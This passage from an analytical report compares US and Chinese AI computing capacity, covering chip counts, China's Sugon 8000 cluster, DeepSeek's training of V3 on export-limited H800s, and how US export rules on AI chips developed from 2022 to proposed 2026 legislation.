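A count of chips inside China leaves out the sites in Southeast Asia that ChinaTalk lists, which have some of the best chips available to Chinese firms. Those chips may be more useful for frontier training than anything at Horinger.

The national ratio also depends on whether China's total includes the chips its firms use abroad. Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that give the United States about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, a roughly fivefold gap. Dan Wang puts the gap at about sevenfold in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) puts it at ninefold in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* ChinaTalk gives a world total of 20 million H100e, and 70% of that is 14 million. This is five times the 2.8 million that Chinese firms can use, but almost eight times the 1.8 million inside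 China. Rented American chips may also be counted in both countries' totals.

All these ratios are smaller than the 26-fold gap in new production because China's stock includes a lot of Nvidia hardware. If China's imports, smuggling and rentals stopped growing, its share of the world's computing power would fall quickly as Nvidia's new chips came into use.

### Scattered, weak and idle capacity

A national total doesn't measure how many chips can work on one job. Colossus 2 alone has about 60% as much computing power as ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimated for all of China a few months earlier, while Horinger has less than 5% of the Chinese total.

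Most of the chips in the total are also weak. ChinaTalk counts about 4.4 million legally imported and Chinese-made chips, which average 0.31 H100e each. They include 1.5 million H20s, 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 470,000 chips from Alibaba's T-Head, which count as 0.15 H100e each. ChinaTalk writes that training clusters need China's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, so a large cluster of them may be difficult to keep running.

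If ChinaTalk's 20% figure is right, chips equivalent to more than 2 million H100s are idle at any moment. Not all of that is waste, because new chips have to be shipped and installed, and training clusters sit idle between runs. Horinger's 76% occupancy rate means about a quarter of its racks are empty. But ChinaTalk has no nationwide measurement of idle capacity and no comparable figure for American fleets, so these estimates don't show how much counting only chips in use would change the gap.

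### Sugon 8000

The Chinese company Sugon put its liquid-cooled cluster in Zhengzhou into operation in July 2026. Some English-language reports, such as Alwihda Info's *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), call it Dawning 8000. The cluster has 100,000 accelerator cards, almost as many chips as Horinger and nearly a quarter as many as Colossus 2.

Sugon 8000's computing power for AI is probably much smaller. According to *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (Chen, 2026), it uses chips from Hygon and other Chinese makers. ChinaTalk counts 160,000 Hygon chips as 26,560 H100e, or 0.17 H100e each. If Sugon 8000's cards are similar, the cluster has about 17,000 H100e, a fifth of Horinger's total and 1.5% of Colossus 2's. A training run of 10^26 operations at 30% MFU would take it almost eight months, even without breakdowns. These estimates are rough because newer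 Hygon chips could be considerably more powerful.

Chinese accounts of the cluster emphasize AI training less than its size suggests. Sugon built the system for both 64-bit scientific computing and AI, and Chen's examples of major applications are simulations of protein folding, water molecules and turbulence. An H100e count does not measure 64-bit arithmetic. Chen also writes that operating 100,000 cards tests a system's network, memory access and energy use, and that people should judge such systems by how well they run real applications. In *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, Wang and Ma (2026) likewise say that scale is not the cluster's most impressive feature.

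By that standard, the published evidence covers far fewer than 100,000 cards. Chen reports that engineers have adapted more than 300 applications to the system and that more than 70 have run on about 10,000 cards. Neither article describes a language model trained on the whole cluster. Meituan reportedly trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which is a larger test.

Sugon 8000 shows that China can build a very large system from its own parts. Horinger has more cards and computing power, but a teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory. Sugon has also begun work on a second system of the same size.

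### Labs and countries

The gap between the labs that train models can differ from the gap between countries. IFP puts the ratio between the leading American and Chinese labs at about 10 to 1 in a December 2026 report. The gap is wider for smaller Chinese developers. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai later spent in a year, and about 35 times as much as MiniMax spent.

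Parrack considers the objection that China's government might be able to narrow this gap by pooling the country's chips. The 1.8 million H100e in China are slightly more than OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Pooling them would be slow and would produce a very mixed collection of hardware, but it would help with experiments and generating data for reinforcement learning.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains why China's chip shortage is hard to see from finished models alone. Export controls can affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A lab can gather enough good chips for one run and still have too few for research and for serving customers. This fits Wang's estimate that American labs lead by only six to nine months, although the United States has about seven times China's computing power.

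### Conclusions that depend on the measure

The United States leads by every measure of AI hardware here, from the fourfold gap in chips made to the 14-fold gap between Horinger and Colossus 2. No plausible correction for memory, idle chips or smuggling reverses that lead. The production gap is too large for better software to close. If a GB300 does as much training as eight to ten Ascends, as Cunningham estimates, and Nvidia makes four times as many chips, the gap in training capacity is about 30- to 40-fold.

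Whether China has enough compute for frontier training depends on the size of the run. Horinger could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a few months. For the run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations that Nesov expects from Anthropic, Horinger would need about two years at 30% MFU with no breakdowns, while Colossus 2 would need 53 days. Chinese labs could still attempt such a run on rented chips, and Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

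Whether China is catching up also depends on the measure. Nvidia sold 5.6 times as many chips as Huawei made in 2025 and will make 3.9 times as many in 2026, so Huawei is catching up in number of chips. But Nvidia's lead in performance per chip is growing, and Epoch AI expects that lead to more than double by 2027, so there is little sign of China closing the gap in total computing power.

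## What export rules have measured, and what happened

China is short of chips partly because the United States restricts which ones it may buy. Since 2022, American rules have limited chips' arithmetic speed, the links between chips, and memory, in different combinations over time. Nvidia designed chips to fit the early versions of the rules, each strong where the rule set no limit, so the rules give a rough test of which limits hold training back.

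The table compares those chips with the originals. Total processing performance (TPP) is again peak speed multiplied by the number of bits. Link bandwidth is the total for both directions, as in the rules.

| Chip | BF16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Made to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | 2022 rule |
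| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 | |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 | 2022 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | 2023 rule |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 | |

### October 2022: arithmetic and links together

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set the first limits. It required a licence to send certain chips to China, which the bureau would normally refuse. The rule covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the measure the bureau now calls total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

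The rule restricted chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. It cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip as the A800. It then did the same to the H100 to make the H800, whose arithmetic speed was more than three times the rule's limit. Both chips kept the originals' full AI arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and the rule did not limit how many customers could buy.

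The bureau also restricted exports for any "supercomputer" in China, which it defined as a system with at least 100 petaFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaFLOP/s of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and three metres high. A limit on whole systems is closer to what matters for a training run, but this one measured the wrong arithmetic, because AI training mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

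It was also hard to tell who had exceeded the limit. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, IFP argued that the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 was probably over it. V3's 2,048 H800s come to only 137 petaFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 67 trillion operations per second per chip. IFP's claim holds only if the cluster was larger or the count includes the tensor cores' much faster, shortened 32-bit format.

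### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million H800-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. By the usual rule, that run took 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's paper on hardware, describes how its engineers fitted the model and the software to the slower links. They gave each eight-chip server eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per chip. An H800 could then send 200 gigabytes per second inside its server and 50 outside, a fourfold drop, compared with ninefold for an H100 with the same card. The main adaptations were:

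- **No tensor parallelism in training.** It sends the most data over the links that Nvidia had cut. DeepSeek still used it selectively when serving the model, to shorten delays.
- **Overlapping work.** A pipeline schedule called DualPipe lets chips compute on one micro-batch while they exchange expert traffic for another.
- **Limits on where tokens go.** Each token uses eight experts, but DeepSeek allowed it to visit at most four servers. A chip sends one copy to each server over the network, and the fast links inside carry it to the right experts.
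- **Shorter numbers.** The chips sent tokens to the experts in FP8, which halved that part of the traffic.

To use these methods, DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip for moving data, which left about 15% of the blocks unavailable for the model's arithmetic. It also needed engineers who could write that software.

Even so, the reported hours imply about 343 trillion useful operations per second on each H800. That is within 9% of the 376 trillion that Nvidia's own training software reached more than a year later, in March 2026, for the same model on H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek's reported total is exactly 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, so it probably leaves out interruptions, as a benchmark does. The comparison somewhat favors the H800, because DeepSeek had designed the model around it.

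A developer who didn't adapt to the slower links would have lost more, but still not much. In the earlier Llama example, which uses tensor parallelism, 16,384 H100s need about 2.5 seconds of arithmetic per step at peak speed. Tensor traffic would add 0.5 seconds on the H100's links and 1.2 seconds on the H800's. If none of that traffic overlapped with computation, a step would take about a fifth longer on H800s, which a buyer could offset with roughly a fifth more chips. Cutting link speed by more than half was therefore a weak restriction on its own.

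DeepSeek's case is little evidence about much larger training runs. V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, and its cluster was small by frontier standards. In Karfakis and colleagues' simulation, halving the bandwidth between servers did no harm until the cluster grew past 2,048 GPUs, the size of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek never faced that cut, because the rule did not restrict its network cards. It also did not train a second model on H100s, so nobody knows what design it would have chosen with faster links, or how much better the model would have been.

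### October 2023: arithmetic without links

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below its limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the condition on links, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China around, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to trigger the strictest controls, so from November 2023 the A800 and H800 needed licences too.

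The bureau added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from combining many small chips that together would equal a restricted one:

**performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more fell under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. Chips with lower densities fell under a lighter procedure that required exporters to notify the bureau before shipping to China.

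An H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. If Nvidia divided it into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,978, well below 4,800, but all eight would need licences because their density would still be 19. If Nvidia divided it into ten equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,582 and none would need a licence. The bureau had thus accepted that many weak chips can replace a strong one, and tried to make this inconvenient, since a buyer of the ten small chips would need far more links to join them.

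Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell below both thresholds for the lighter controls. Its TPP is 2,368, and the threshold for chips of its density was 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, and the threshold for chips of its TPP was 3.2. The rule no longer covered links and had never covered memory, so Nvidia restored the H100's full link speed and fitted faster memory.

This rule did far more to slow pretraining. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes 36,000 H100s, perhaps 44,000 H800s if the developer doesn't compensate for the slower links, and 240,000 H20s. But the H20's memory made it good at generating text, so buyers could still use it to serve models and to produce answers for reinforcement learning.

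### December 2024 and April 2025: memory

The next limit applied to memory not yet built into an AI chip. The bureau required licences for HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered every HBM stack then in production. Its reason, given in the Federal Register (2024), was that memory is a bottleneck in fast processors. A stack in an H100 supplies 670 gigabytes per second from little more than a square centimetre, which is about three times the limit. As with performance density, the bureau chose bandwidth per area so that designers could not get round the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

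The rule did not require Nvidia to change any chip, because it treated HBM already packaged with a processor as part of that processor. It targeted Chinese chip designers, who relied on imported HBM, but still let China import HBM inside Nvidia's H20 chips. Based on ChinaTalk's count of H20 sales, those chips gave China a total of about 6 million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than one and a half times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

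On Huawei, the limit seems to have worked, since HBM is now the bottleneck in its production, although stockpiles and smuggling delayed the effect.

In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 was strong in both, and the 2023 rule had not restricted either. The stated reason for the change was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. IFP had argued that this was already happening, citing H20s that Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, had installed in a facility used to train a large model.

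Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments. But the restriction didn't last long enough to test how limiting memory bandwidth affects Chinese labs. Axios (2025) reported that by August the White House had confirmed that sales could go ahead if the government received 15% of the revenue. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected that this gave the government an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI.

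### 2026: the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the details in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It still refuses by default anything above either limit.

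AMD's MI325X falls just within both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both. There is no limit on link bandwidth, though applicants have to report it.

The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20. That is about right for arithmetic, where the ratio is 6.7, but the H200 has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. The gain is therefore large for pretraining but small for generating text in small batches. With enough licensed H200s, a Chinese lab could again do the 90-day run of 10^26 operations on 36,000 chips, and those chips would have better links and memory than the H800.

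The rules still limit quantity. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that product received by American customers. If American customers had received a million H200s, 500,000 could go to China. In H100-equivalents, that would be more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. It would also be close to the number needed for the 1.5 × 10^27 operations that Nesov expects Anthropic's next run to use. The limit applies to each product separately, so another eligible chip would have its own quota.

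Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Buyers that rent out computing power have to screen their users.

### The position in December 2026

The H200 policy is still in force. On 2 June, the House Select Committee on China welcomed the administration's decision to block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China as well (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

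Congress is close to writing a stricter limit into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would make the current policy's upper limit a law that the administration could not relax by itself.

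Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain over the export measures, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The package was on a fast track by 9 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the new support partly to questions about whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export law.

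### Capping a country's total

All the main export rules so far have been based on individual chips. In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed adding a limit on China's total AI computing power. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), he wanted to hold that total to 10% of America's and to let China buy chips only marginally better than those it can make at scale.

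The case for capping a country's total computing power is that research, inference and the number of AI agents it can run all depend on that total. A limit on each chip doesn't stop a buyer from ordering more chips. In related testimony to the Senate in June 2026, David Feith said that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale, because developers need vast amounts of computing to train larger models, run experiments and deploy the results (Feith, 2026).

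With the estimates in the previous section, the cap would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, fewer than China already has inside its borders. Read literally, the cap would have allowed no exports. It would rise as America built more, but China's own production would rise too. The 90% range for China's total is wider than the cap itself, so officials would be setting export quotas from a number they cannot measure well enough.

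A cap on a country's total computing power also does not limit the size of its largest training run. A country with 1.4 million H100-equivalents could still put 100,000 of them into one cluster and complete 10^26 operations in about a month. The cap would mainly limit how many experiments its labs could run and how many users they could serve.

### Capping each chip

Moolenaar's later bill drops the national total. He said that objective metrics would give American companies a level playing field while keeping them from selling China the best chips (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*, American companies could sell an adversary chips with up to 110% of the performance of those it already makes at home at scale. "At scale"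 could mean enough to meet at least 25% of the adversary's annual demand. The Commerce Department would publish the underlying measurements, including processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity.

Limiting the performance of each chip is easier to enforce than limiting a country's total computing power, because a laboratory can test a chip directly. It also gives Chinese companies a reason to keep buying American chips, because the permitted ones would be slightly better than local ones.

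The result depends on which measure the department uses. If the benchmark is the Ascend 950DT, which has a TPP of about 8,000, the TPP ceiling is 8,800. The H20 is well under that ceiling, and the H200 is far over it. But the H200 passes on memory capacity, with 141 gigabytes against a ceiling of 158, and on link speed, because its links are slower than the 950DT's.

Choosing the benchmark chip would be contentious too. Using the Ascend 910C would raise the TPP ceiling to about 13,700, but Moolenaar has argued in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China that the chip was really made in Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, which would satisfy the 25% test only if China's demand were below 1.3 million chips. If demand were higher, the 950PR might become the benchmark instead. Its memory is slower, so a memory bandwidth test would then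 exclude the H20.

The bill as described does not limit the number of chips, whatever benchmark it uses. Chips at the 8,800 ceiling would peak at about 550 trillion BF16 operations per second. About 65,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, if their links and memory allowed the usual efficiency. Such a rule makes a frontier run more expensive for China and means it needs more chips, but does not prevent it. Combining the two caps, as Moolenaar first proposed, would close that gap but bring back the problem of counting.

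### Objections to the limits

Nvidia opposes tight limits of either kind. On a call with investors in May 2025, Huang argued that China will have AI with or without American chips, and that the choice is whether that AI runs on American technology. He said keeping Nvidia out of China protects Chinese chipmakers from competition and makes them stronger abroad. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress had passed on a constituent's similar warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep its controls focused.

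The argument is somewhat persuasive over the long run, because sales that Nvidia loses can pay for Huawei's next chips and bring more developers to Huawei's software. It is weaker for the next few years, because the shortage of HBM keeps Huawei from quickly making more chips for extra customers. Nvidia also has billions of dollars in sales at stake, having sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the government restricted them.

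China's government objected on other grounds, calling the curbs a threat to global supply chains when Congress moved to include the three bills in the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Supporters of export controls complain that the US government keeps undermining its own rules. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, write that the government cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China. The H200 policy is a good example, because it removes the 2023 rule's main obstacle to large pretraining runs.
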